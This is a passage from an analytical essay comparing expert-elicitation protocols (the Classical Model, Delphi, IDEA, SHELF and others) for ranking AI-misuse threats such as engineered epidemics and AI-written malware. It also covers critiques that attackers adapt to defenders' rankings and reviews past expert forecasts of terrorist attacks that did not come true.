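A bigger gap is that the rule rewards honesty only on questions the organisers score. An employee of an AI company could answer every calibration question sincerely, earn a high weight and then understate the risk from the company's products. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, Cooke accepts that gaming is possible in theory but thinks it would be easy to spot. In all his group's applications, he suspected only one expert of letting business interests affect the answers. AI panels may be harder to police, because many of the people who know the most about the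 newest systems work for the companies that sell them. Hanea and Nane describe questionnaires that mix calibration and target questions in random order, which would make it harder to be honest only on the scored ones. Experts would still recognise a question about a deliberate epidemic as a target question.

### Scoring as validation

The most persuasive argument for the Classical Model is that it provides evidence of experts' accuracy. When a panel answers only questions whose answers are unknown, nobody can tell how good its probabilities are, and the client has to rely on the members' reputations. Cooke and Goossens tell clients who dislike testing experts that "without scoring we can never validate our experts". They want elicitation to meet the standards of other scientific data. Other people should be able to check the results, the organisers should test the judgments against observations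 and reward honest answers, and nobody should judge an expert before the scores are in.

Cooke also wants the panel and its client to agree on the method before they see the result. The experts needn't believe the combined answer themselves, but anyone who later rejects it has to show a flaw in the method. This would be useful for an AI threat ranking, since companies and government departments will often have a stake in which threat comes first.

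Reputation is a poor substitute for testing experts' accuracy. Colson and Cooke (2018) cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another followed years of experience and publication records, but not performance. They also report that weighting experts by citations can produce combined judgments with unacceptably low accuracy.

Critics object that calibration questions may not represent the target questions. Cooke answers by asking whether they would give two experts equal weight on the target questions if one had been accurate and informative on the calibration questions and the other wildly overconfident. Few people would, if both sets of questions came from the same field. But the example is extreme, and it doesn't justify giving one expert twice the weight of another for scoring 0.8 instead of 0.4.

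The argument is stronger for scoring experts than for weighting them. A panel can ask calibration questions, score its equally weighted pool and keep equal weights if the pool does well. Equally weighted pools usually do. Cooke (2022) lists 58 studies from 2006 to 2021, and the equally weighted pool had a statistical accuracy above 0.05 in 55 of them. The performance-weighted pool also exceeded 0.05 in 55. Cooke and Goossens accept that there is no scientific objection to equal weights when the pool's accuracy is acceptable.

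Performance weighting mostly narrows the ranges. Its pool was more informative than the equally weighted pool in 56 of the 58 studies and more accurate in 45. These counts overstate its advantage because they use the same questions that set the weights, but it also did better in most of the 33 earlier studies when Colson and Cooke tested it on questions they hadn't used to set the weights. In the Great Lakes study, the equally weighted pool's ranges were on average 34 percent wider, but the two pools gave similar medians for the damage. Narrower ranges help someone deciding how large a reserve to hold, but they may do little to change the order of a list of threats.

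Some evidence suggests that performance weighting improves the central estimates too. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) estimated that performance-weighted pools improved on the average of the experts' medians by 58 percent, while equally weighted pools improved on it by 29 percent.

### What it costs and who has used it

The 33 studies each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions, most often ten. Cooke (2022) calls ten a compromise, enough to detect large differences between experts without exhausting them. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when there are no more than 35 target questions and the panel can meet for a day or more.

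Organisers usually try out the questions on one or two specialists first, then train the panel and interview each member separately. Cooke says an interview must not exceed four hours, which he already considers gruelling. Most of the studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed took one to three person-months, and dropping the calibration questions would save only part of that. For a government ranking threats that could kill thousands of people, that effort is trivial. A shortage of people who can run such a study may be the greater obstacle. Cooke told an interviewer that the main challenge for the field is "finding enough qualified analysts."

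More than a hundred panels have used the method. Volcanologists on Montserrat adopted it in the 1990s to assess the hazard from an erupting volcano, and have run elicitations regularly since. In a 2018 study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Weighting the experts equally gave an accuracy score of 0.13, while weighting them by performance gave 0.94. The World Health Organization used the method to estimate how much illness comes from contaminated food, with 72 experts spread over 134 overlapping panels. Those experts were interviewed remotely and did worse than experts in the other studies, which were mostly face-to-face. Colson and Cooke (2018) suspect the remote format may be the reason, which is a concern for AI panels that meet only online.

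A few studies cover topics closer to AI misuse. In one, for a British health agency, 12 experts estimated how the dose of a bioterror agent affects the chance of illness. Performance weighting raised the pool's accuracy score from 0.41 to 0.68 and its information score from 0.24 to 0.66. In an information security study with 13 experts, performance weighting lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.80 to 0.71, and raised information from 1.0 to 1.7. The bioterror panel estimated a biological relationship that researchers can partly study in animals, not whether anyone would release the agent.

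## The case for structured discussion

Calibration questions can show how well an expert usually judges, but not why that expert disagrees with the others about one threat. Supporters of structured discussion want to learn the reason before anyone calculates an average. On the panel that gave threat Y chances of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 10 percent, the equally weighted average was 2.6 percent. If the fourth expert misplaced a decimal point and meant 1 percent, the average should be 0.33 percent. If instead the fourth expert knows of a laboratory trial in which novices succeeded, and the others would raise their answers to 3 percent on hearing about it, the average should be 4.75 percent. Threat X, at 1 percent, ranks above Y in the first case and below it in the second.

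Experts may disagree because they have different evidence or because they are answering different questions. Both happened when Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 participants to forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find, on average, per two-minute tow at a particular reef. The answer was 0.14. One participant had mistakenly written 60, which alone adds 6 to the average of a group of ten, and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. Another had been wrong about where the reef was and lowered their best guess to 4.

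Ambiguity can also affect a whole panel. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models repeat a study of ransomware risk that human experts had already completed, and the models' answers differed systematically from the experts'. The written reasons showed that the question was unclear about which earlier events to take as given. When they clarified the question and reran the models, the estimates were consistent.

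Discussion can spread mistakes too. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, notes that a group has at least as much information as any of its members, but also at least as much misinformation. He cites studies in which the person who talked the most had a strong influence on the group's opinion, although influence had no significant correlation with competence. Committees also waste time on irrelevant material and press their members to compromise. Experiments have found both gains and losses from discussion, so its value depends heavily on the procedure.

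Experts on AI threats also can't share everything they know. An intelligence official may have to keep a plot secret, and a virologist who explained exactly which laboratory step AI makes easier could help an attacker. They can still use this knowledge in their estimates, but the rest of the panel can't check their reasons.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In its first panel, seven experts chose the American industries that an enemy should bomb and estimated how many atomic bombs it would need to cut munitions output by a given amount. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

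Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, explains the standard version with a forecast of the world's population in 2000. It uses four questionnaires:

1. Each expert privately gives an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4.
2. The organisers send everyone the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. The experts may revise their estimates, and they give their reasons.
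3. The organisers send the new figures with a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates. The experts say which arguments they find unconvincing and why, and may revise again.
4. The organisers summarise the counterarguments, and the experts give final estimates. The median is the group's answer.

The experts never talk to one another, and nobody knows who gave which estimate or argument. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to abandon a view, since they haven't defended it in public. In a variant that Dalkey describes, only people whose answers are far from the median, for example outside the interquartile range, have to justify them. This draws out unusual evidence, but it also gives busy experts a reason to move towards the median to avoid the extra work.

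In the bombing study, the highest estimate of the number of bombs was about 100 times the lowest at first, and about 3 times the lowest after five questionnaires. But the experts' lists of target industries remained very different, and only steel appeared on all of them. A panel on AI threats could likewise agree on a 1 percent probability of an epidemic while its members imagined different attackers and pathogens. Organisers should therefore compare the scenarios behind the final estimates as well as the numbers.

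Dalkey regarded a spread of final answers as normal, but many later users have made consensus the goal. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, report definitions of consensus that range from 51 to 80 percent agreement. A version from the European Food Safety Authority avoids the problem by having experts give probability distributions, which the organisers average after a fixed number of rounds. RAND itself published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and recommended more rigorous questionnaires.

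### The nominal group technique

Delbecq and Van de Ven designed the nominal group technique for people who can meet in person. Unlike the other protocols here, it usually starts without a list of options. McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, describe four stages:

1. Members spend up to 20 minutes silently writing down their own ideas.
2. The facilitator goes round the room and takes one idea from each person at a time, without discussion, until nobody has more.
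3. The group discusses the ideas to make sure everyone understands them, and may merge similar ones.
4. Each member confidentially picks a fixed number of ideas, usually five, and gives 5 points to the most important, 4 to the next, and so on. The facilitator adds up the points.

The second and third stages can take up to half an hour each, so a group can cover one question in about two hours. A guide from the University of Kentucky, adapted from a 1975 book by the inventors and a colleague, adds a second silent ranking. McMillan and colleagues note that organisers usually group people of similar status together, because junior members may not want to contradict senior ones. A junior malware analyst might hesitate to disagree with the head of a security agency, even though the vote is confidential.

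The technique is useful for finding threats that the organisers have overlooked, but its points are a poor measure of risk. Suppose three of seven members give an engineered epidemic 5 points and the other four leave it off their lists, while all seven give voice-cloning fraud 3 points. Fraud then ranks higher, 21 to 15. The totals don't measure how likely either threat is or how many people it could kill, and a member who thinks the epidemic is a hundred times worse than anything else can give it only 5 points.

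Forecasters have adapted the technique to numerical forecasts. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes a version in which each person makes a forecast alone and explains it to the group. The members then assess the forecasts anonymously, and the moderator combines them, usually in a linear pool.

### SHELF

A group that uses the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF) ends by agreeing on a single probability distribution. According to Soares and colleagues, an experienced facilitator first interviews each expert separately. The expert may, for example, distribute chips among bins that cover the possible values, with each chip representing an equal share of the probability. The experts then meet, usually in person. The facilitator shows them the individual distributions, asks them to explain their differences and tries to bring them to a common view. Software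 fits curves to their judgments so they can see what those judgments imply.

If the experts disagree, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. The experts can answer without giving up their own opinions. In the malware pilot, one group put the chance of success at 55 to 60 percent and the other put it at 33 percent. An observer who found both groups' arguments plausible would spread probability over the range from about 30 to 60 percent. If one argument turned out to rest on a mistake, the observer would largely ignore the estimates that depended on it, whereas an equally weighted average would still give them the same weight as the others.

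Soares and colleagues describe a SHELF study of how long patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, survive after a new cell therapy. Clinicians all saw the same survival curve from a shorter trial and estimated how it would continue. They then discussed the anonymised estimates and agreed on a joint one. A panel on engineered pathogens would have no comparable starting point.

The main danger is that pressure to agree makes the final distribution too narrow. The impartial observer is supposed to prevent this, but much depends on the facilitator. Soares and colleagues suggest SHELF for subjects with little evidence, where experts can learn from one another, and warn against consensus methods when a decision-maker needs to see how far experts disagree. Both conditions apply to engineered epidemics, so a panel that used SHELF on them should publish the individual distributions from the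 first step alongside the agreed one.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Its supporters want to keep the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree. In the reef study, the procedure took five weeks:

1. The organisers recruited people with varied backgrounds. They asked participants to nominate three people they considered experts, and three who were not experts but might have some insight.
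2. Participants investigated the questions on their own and gave private estimates within two weeks.
3. The organisers divided them at random into eight groups of nine or ten and sent each group its members' anonymised estimates, comments and average.
4. For ten days, participants sent comments and questions to a facilitator, who circulated them daily. The facilitator asked people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning.
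5. Participants gave a second private estimate.
6. The organisers averaged the second estimates.

Of the 76 people who gave first estimates, 58 completed the second round, and 45 of those changed at least one answer. The other 13 confirmed that they had reviewed their answers.

The malware pilot followed the same protocol in a two-hour video meeting. For each of the five exercises, experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. Murray and colleagues kept the groups small because groups of more than five tend not to use everyone's opinion, and they put people from the same organisation in different groups. Even so, the organisers confirmed the two misreadings of the question only after the workshop. Catching such errors is one of the main purposes of the discussion, but five minutes gives each person in a group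 of five only about a minute to speak.

IDEA panels estimate quantities with a four-part question:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give the bounds first so that they don't anchor on a best guess, which means starting from one number and staying too close to it. They choose their own confidence level, which helps against overconfidence, but one expert may then give a 60 percent range and another a 95 percent range. The organisers therefore have to rescale the answers before comparing them:

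new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × target confidence ÷ stated confidence

new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × target confidence ÷ stated confidence

Suppose an expert's best guess for next year's reported losses to AI fraud is $1.2 billion, and the expert is 70 percent confident that the true figure lies between $0.85 billion and $1.9 billion. To get a 90 percent range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.29. The lower distance grows from $0.35 billion to $0.45 billion and the upper distance from $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion, so the new range is $0.75 billion to $2.1 billion.

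The formula would be exact if the expert considered every value in the wider range equally likely, but most people think values near their best guess are more likely than distant ones. If the expert's beliefs are roughly bell-shaped, the distances should grow by a factor of 1.59, which gives a range of $0.64 billion to $2.31 billion. The expert would then have only about 82 percent confidence in the formula's "90 percent" range. This brings back some of the overconfidence the four-part question was meant to remove.

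Hemming and colleagues rescaled the ranges to 80 percent. They say they did this mainly to make the ranges comparable for discussion, and that other methods make little difference to the graphs. They also tell participants to correct any rescaled range that doesn't match their beliefs. This is a reasonable defence of rescaling if participants do check, but the organisers also use the rescaled ranges to score participants. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* warns that rescaling adds noise to tests of calibration.

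The formula works worst for quantities that could vary by large multiples. If an expert's best guess is 10 successful attacks on water plants, and they are 50 percent confident that the number will be between 2 and 40, the formula gives a 90 percent range of −4.4 to 64. Hemming and colleagues cut such ranges off at the nearest possible value, which here is zero. Rescaling the logarithms instead would give about 0.6 to 121, which better suits an expert who thinks in multiples.

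The four answers also don't define a full probability distribution. The "best guess" could be a mean, a median or the most likely value, and experts don't state how probability is split outside the range. Organisers therefore can't score these answers with the Classical Model unless they ask more questions. In the reef study, organisers averaged the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately. This quantile averaging can produce a narrow range that none of the experts believes. An AI threat panel could keep IDEA's two rounds of private estimates but ask for 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so that it could use a linear pool and performance weights.

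When asking for a probability, organisers can leave out the fourth question. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, a study of whether social science findings would hold up when repeated, used only the bounds and the best estimate. IDEA can also produce a priority list. In the *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants submitted issues, scored them privately and anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. The organisers then combined the second scores.

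### Deliberative risk ranking

Members of a nominal group can vote for a threat without knowing much about it. Florig and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wanted people to start from the same facts, and in 2001 they published a deliberative method for ranking risks. They tested it on hazards at an imaginary school.

Analysts first choose the hazards to rank and the attributes to compare them on, such as expected deaths per year, deaths in the worst plausible event and how well scientists understand the risk. They then write a summary sheet for each hazard in the same format. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards alone. Participants also say how much weight each attribute should have, and the organisers calculate a second ranking from those weights. If the two rankings differ, the participant can consider why. The group then meets, discusses its reasons and draws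 up a joint ranking. Finally, each member ranks the hazards again alone, so the organisers can see who still disagrees with the group.

Lundberg and Willis later applied the method to ten homeland security hazards, including hurricanes, pandemic influenza, anthrax attacks, nuclear terrorism and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Their task closely resembles ranking AI threats because the list combined hazards with long records and attacks that have rarely or never happened.

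The sheets separate questions of fact from questions of value. A virologist knows no better than anyone else whether 1,000 deaths matter more than $10 billion in losses, so members of the public or elected officials could do the ranking while specialists supply the numbers. But the numbers for rare attacks still require a separate elicitation. If a sheet gives the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic as 1 percent, every participant starts from that figure, and groups may agree closely because they have all read the same doubtful estimate. The sheet should at least show Righetti's full range of 0.15 to 13 percent.

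### Choosing a protocol

| Protocol | Anonymity | Cost | Panel size | Final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Complete among members | At least a month for two rounds, three to four months for three | Seven on the first panel; about 15 suggested, often more | Median and spread of final answers |
| Nominal group | Open discussion, confidential vote | About two hours per question, plus travel | Seven at most recommended; 2 to 14 in practice | List of ideas with points |
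| SHELF | First estimates can be anonymous; discussion is open | Individual interviews, a meeting and an experienced facilitator | A group small enough to discuss together | One agreed distribution |
| IDEA | Estimates anonymous in both rounds | From a two-hour online meeting to five weeks by email | Groups of up to five or ten, with several groups if needed | Average of final private estimates, with a range |
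| Deliberative ranking | Individual rankings made alone, open discussion | Research for every risk sheet, plus a meeting | Small groups, with several if needed | Group ranking and final individual rankings |

Soares and colleagues found little or no empirical evidence for choosing one of their five protocols over another, so the choice depends mostly on what the organisers need. A government could use a nominal group to list AI threats, IDEA to estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and deliberative ranking to decide how to compare deaths with financial losses. SHELF would make sense for the estimates if officials needed a single distribution that the whole panel would defend.

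Cost limits how many threats a panel can cover. Lorenz and Fritz note that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour, and that a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years. They propose replacing the experts with language models that play five different specialists, while another model summarises the arguments between rounds. In single-round tests, the models estimated how often AI agents succeed at security tasks, and the two leading models' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. However, the models had seen the results of other agents on the same tasks, and their plausibility ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time. These results are weak support for using the models to estimate the risk of an epidemic. The models could still be useful for trying out a questionnaire, so that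 organisers can fix ambiguous questions before experts spend time on them.

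## The case against ranking deliberate attacks by expert numbers, and the panels that failed

Every method described so far assumes that a threat has a probability that experts can estimate. That assumption is reasonable for earthquakes and equipment failures, but some analysts reject it for deliberate attacks, because attackers choose what to do and can take the defender's ranking into account. Better calibration and averaging wouldn't help if the probability changes as soon as somebody acts on the estimate.

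Their usual target is a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security has used for terrorism:

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences if it succeeds

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, trace this approach to studies of nuclear reactor accidents. The model of AI-assisted crime from Murray, Barrett and colleagues has a similar structure but uses the number of attackers and attempts instead of the probability of attack.

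### How guarding a target moves the attack

Suppose a criminal group plans to use AI-written malware against either water utilities or hospitals. A successful attack on either would cost $100 million. The chance of success is 50 percent against the utilities and 40 percent against the hospitals, so the group leans towards the utilities. A panel correctly estimates a 90 percent chance that the group will attack the utilities and a 10 percent chance that it will attack the hospitals. The expected loss is $45 million for the utilities and $4 million for the hospitals, so the utilities rank first.

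The government can cut the chance of success by 40 percentage points in total, divided between the two targets as it likes. The last two columns give the expected loss in millions of dollars.

| Defence | Success against utilities | Success against hospitals | Loss if the 90/10 split still holds | Loss if the group picks the weaker target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 49 | 50 |
| All 40 points on utilities | 10% | 40% | 13 | 40 |
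| 20 points on each | 30% | 20% | 29 | 30 |
| 25 on utilities, 15 on hospitals | 25% | 25% | 25 | 25 |

The panel's numbers imply that the government should spend everything on the utilities and expect to lose $13 million. The forecast was accurate when the panel made it, but once the government acts on it, the group attacks the hospitals instead, and the expected loss is $40 million. The best plan makes both targets equally hard to attack, and a planner can find it without estimating which one the group will choose.

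How much this matters depends on how easily attackers can switch targets. A former employee with a grudge against one utility won't attack a hospital instead, but fraudsters who clone voices can phone a different company the same afternoon.

Brown and Cox describe two more extreme cases, in which the attacker can read the ranking. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who avoids the top two because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look too difficult, will carry out the third. The two attacks the experts ranked highest then have a probability of zero. Another attacker may trust the experts and carry out whichever attack they rank most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack then happens whatever it is, so a randomly ordered list would have been just as accurate.

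Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers may learn things the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills one million people if the target is unprotected, 100,000 if the defender spends the whole budget on it, and 200,000 if the defender splits the budget. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so the defender should apparently protect only B.

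But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A. Protecting only B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. Brown and Cox also consider attackers who can investigate neither plan or both. (If both plans would work, they assume the attacker uses A.) Their figures imply these expected deaths:

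| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack B | Deaths if only B is protected | Deaths if the budget is split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out has no single correct probability for attack B. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the plan with the least bad worst case, which here means splitting the budget. With that plan, 60,000 more people die if the attacker can learn nothing, but 198,000 fewer die if the attacker can investigate both plans. The advice works well when there are only a few plausible cases. With a longer list, the worst case may be so far-fetched that preparing for it wastes money, and someone still has to judge which cases are plausible.

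Records of past attacks can mislead the defender too. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, 46 percent of type A attacks succeeded but only 11 percent of type B attacks, so A looks like the greater weakness. The picture changes when the attackers are separated by skill:

| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
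| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For both groups, B is about twice as likely to succeed. B looks harder only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. If the government strengthens its defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. In a reply to critics, Brown and Cox write that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know something the analysts don't.

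But they go too far in claiming that expert probabilities for what nations, combatants and political leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. They cite Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts, but his later tournaments identified people who did much better than chance.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006 and was due to repeat it every two years. At the department's request, a committee of scientists reviewed the assessment in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008).

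The committee found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also found that the probability models were needlessly complicated, and that some were far more detailed than the data could support. Analysts could fix these problems and still rely on expert numbers. The committee's more fundamental objection was that the assessment didn't treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries and paid too little attention to what the government could do about the risk.

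The Department of Homeland Security replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions. In 2011 Brown and Cox complained that the department was still using expert judgments of threat, vulnerability and consequence instead of modelling how attackers decide.

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, takes a more moderate position. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he considers elicitation a valuable addition to other evidence, but warns that on some topics no expert's knowledge provides a basis for prediction.

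An AI threat estimate often combines questions that experts can answer from experience with questions that nobody can. A virologist knows from laboratory work how often trained people fail to grow a particular virus. Nobody has comparable experience for judging whether some unknown group will decide to try in 2028. If a panel gives only one probability for the whole attack, readers can't separate the well-founded part from the guess. It would be better to ask the virologist only about the laboratory work and to present the chance of an attempt as an assumption that readers can change.

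Morgan adds that elicitation should build on the best available studies rather than serve as a cheap alternative to research, and that organisers should use it only when those studies leave decision-makers with too little evidence to decide. Researchers can directly test whether AI helps novices with a laboratory task, so a panel's opinion should be a last resort for that part of the estimate.

### Replies from people who use the numbers

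Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the department's formula in 2010. As Brown and Cox quote them, expected consequences are "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They also argued that every probability, whether it concerns a terrorist or a storm, depends on what the forecaster currently knows.

That is true, but attackers, unlike storms, can change their plans in response to defences. The reply works better for people who don't intend to change the defences. For example, an insurer setting next year's premiums can use one well-calibrated probability of an attack given the defences that will be in place. The reply works less well for a government deciding which threats to work on first, because the government intends to change the defences.

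The organisers can instead ask for conditional estimates of how likely each attack would be after a specified change in defences. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its epidemic panel for estimates under several combinations of AI capabilities and safeguards. In the malware example, the panel would give separate probabilities for each of the four defence plans, and a competent panel would see that protecting only the utilities makes the hospitals the more likely target. The difficulty is the number of questions, because ten threats with three possible levels of defence against each produce 59,049 combinations.

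A game model reduces that number. Experts estimate how likely each attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do, and the model calculates which attack a rational opponent would choose. The last column of the malware table is a very simple example. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists a bioterrorism model of this type by Parnell, Smith and Moxley among the papers in the dispute. Such models need an assumption about what attackers want. If the malware group cared more about publicity than damage, a model based on damage could predict the wrong target. Brown and Cox accept this kind of modelling but object to replacing it with a probability.

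Another solution is to rank defences instead of attacks. In the study behind the Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 domain experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. Both groups also forecast how much specific policies would change the risk. People who disagree fivefold about a risk may still agree on which policy would reduce it most, which is enough to choose between policies against the same threat.

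A policy that halves the risk of nuclear catastrophe lowers it by 2.5 percentage points if the experts are right and by 0.5 if the superforecasters are. A government has to decide which group to believe before it can compare that policy with one against engineered pathogens.

Brown and Cox would move money towards resilience, the ability of a system to keep working or recover quickly after a disruption. A water utility that can run its pumps by hand is better off after a cyberattack, a storm or an equipment failure, so its managers don't need to know which is most likely. This is good advice for infrastructure, but some threats, such as voice-cloning fraud, have no equivalent.

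Expert numbers also have a practical defence. Booker, a statistician who has written on eliciting the risk of nuclear war, notes that experts may be the only source of information on such rare events for long periods. Officials who refuse to use expert numbers still have to divide a budget, and no one else can see the probabilities they assume.

The adaptive-attacker argument is therefore strong against the common practice of giving each attack a fixed probability, multiplying it by the damage and defending against whichever attack ranks highest. It is much weaker against estimates of damage or technical difficulty. It also matters less when attackers have no close substitute for the attack that the government makes harder.

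### Testing old forecasts fairly

Critics also point to panels whose warnings didn't come true. A fairer test of a forecast is how likely the actual outcome would have been if the forecast had been right. The less likely the outcome, the stronger the evidence against the forecast. One quiet period can't refute a 50 percent forecast, because a quiet period had a 50 percent chance even if the forecast was right.

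| Who was asked | Forecast | Outcome | Chance of that outcome if the forecast was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 security experts, 2004–05 | 29 to 40% for each of four kinds of attack within ten years | None happened | About 20% |
| Nine-member US commission, 2008 | More than 50% for an attack by the end of 2013, unless the world acted | None happened | Just under 50% |
| 59 biosecurity experts, 2015 | 57.5% for a biological attack within ten years | None known | 42.5% |
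| Medical experts, 2005 | 15% for bird flu spreading efficiently between people within three years | It did not | 85% |
| Experts from other fields, 2005 | 60% for the same event | It did not | 40% |
| NASA managers, before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 for the loss of a shuttle on any flight | Loss on the 25th flight | 0.025% |

Only the shuttle estimate clearly fails this test. The others may still have been poor forecasts, but the outcomes alone don't prove it. A warning may also have prompted governments to prevent the attack. Since these cases are well known partly because the forecasts look bad, we can't use them to estimate how often expert panels fail.

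### Forecasts of terrorist attacks

Senator Richard Lugar, who had helped create the American programme for securing Soviet weapons, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts and received 85 replies. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, gives the average estimates for the next ten years:

- 29.2 percent for a nuclear explosion in an attack
- 32.6 percent for a major biological terrorist attack
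- 30.5 percent for a major chemical one
- 39.8 percent for a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material over much of a city

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had occurred nearly twenty years later. For chemical attacks, this depends on the definition, because Lugar asked about an attack with "numerous fatalities" but gave no number. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine and killed dozens of people, though the explosions caused most of the deaths.

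If the four attacks were independent, the averages would imply about a 20 percent chance that none would happen in ten years. Lugar warned that they weren't independent, and suggested that the combined risk was as high as 70 percent, which leaves a 30 percent chance of no attack. Someone who had given each attack a 1 percent chance would have put the chance of none at 96 percent. None of the attacks happened, an outcome three to five times more likely under that person's estimates than under the panel's. That is a good reason to suspect that the panel's estimates were too high, but it doesn't prove it. The four respondents who considered a nuclear attack certain were wrong.

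Some critics have been less careful. The five-year estimates implied about a 39 percent chance of no attack, yet Arms Control Wonk (2009) noted after four years that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for them to be valid. Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictions poor, partly because so few of them answered zero, but that is too strict because zero wasn't the only reasonable answer.

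Their criticism of how the experts answered is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on what happened afterwards. Booker and colleagues reconstructed 651 individual answers from the published charts. The kind of attack and the length of the period together explained only 8 percent of the variation, so the answers varied mostly for reasons other than which threat the question was about. Answers from 50 to 59 percent made up 12.3 percent of the total, compared with 4.5 percent for the range below and 3.7 percent for the range above, probably because many experts answered 50 percent when they had no idea.

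The survey also shows that averages can be weak evidence for a ranking. Lugar's report called a biological attack "slightly more likely" than a nuclear one over five years because the average estimates were 19.7 and 16.4 percent. Booker and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Their test is somewhat too strict because it assumes the widest possible disagreement, with every expert answering either 0 or 100. Their analysis of the individual answers did confirm that the panel considered a dirty bomb more likely than a nuclear attack.

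Lugar chose experts whose opinions he respected, although he tried to include both the left and the right. One of the 85 was Sam Nunn, who had created the weapons programme with him. Nobody on the panel thought their country was spending too much on preventing proliferation, and 79 percent thought it was spending too little. Some critics cited by Booker and colleagues suspect that security experts overstate threats because people who worry about them are more likely to enter the field, and because a greater threat makes their expertise more valuable. Critics could suspect AI threat panels of overstating threats for the same reasons.

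Lugar wrote that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but most readers ignored this. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey up to mid-2023, and only 14 of them criticised its methods or results. Of the 94 that quoted specific figures, 14 mentioned how much the answers varied.

The 2008 forecast came from a commission that Congress had set up to study the prevention of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes the report, in which the commission said that such an attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 was "more likely than not" unless "the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The forecast wasn't independent of Lugar's survey, since Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, took part in both.

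Other writers soon made the forecast stronger. D'Agostino and Martin's *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* (2009) kept "more likely than not" but left out the condition in its summary. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, 2011) said the commission considered an attack "very likely". The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reported that the prediction had already drawn more attention and criticism than the commission's 15 recommendations.

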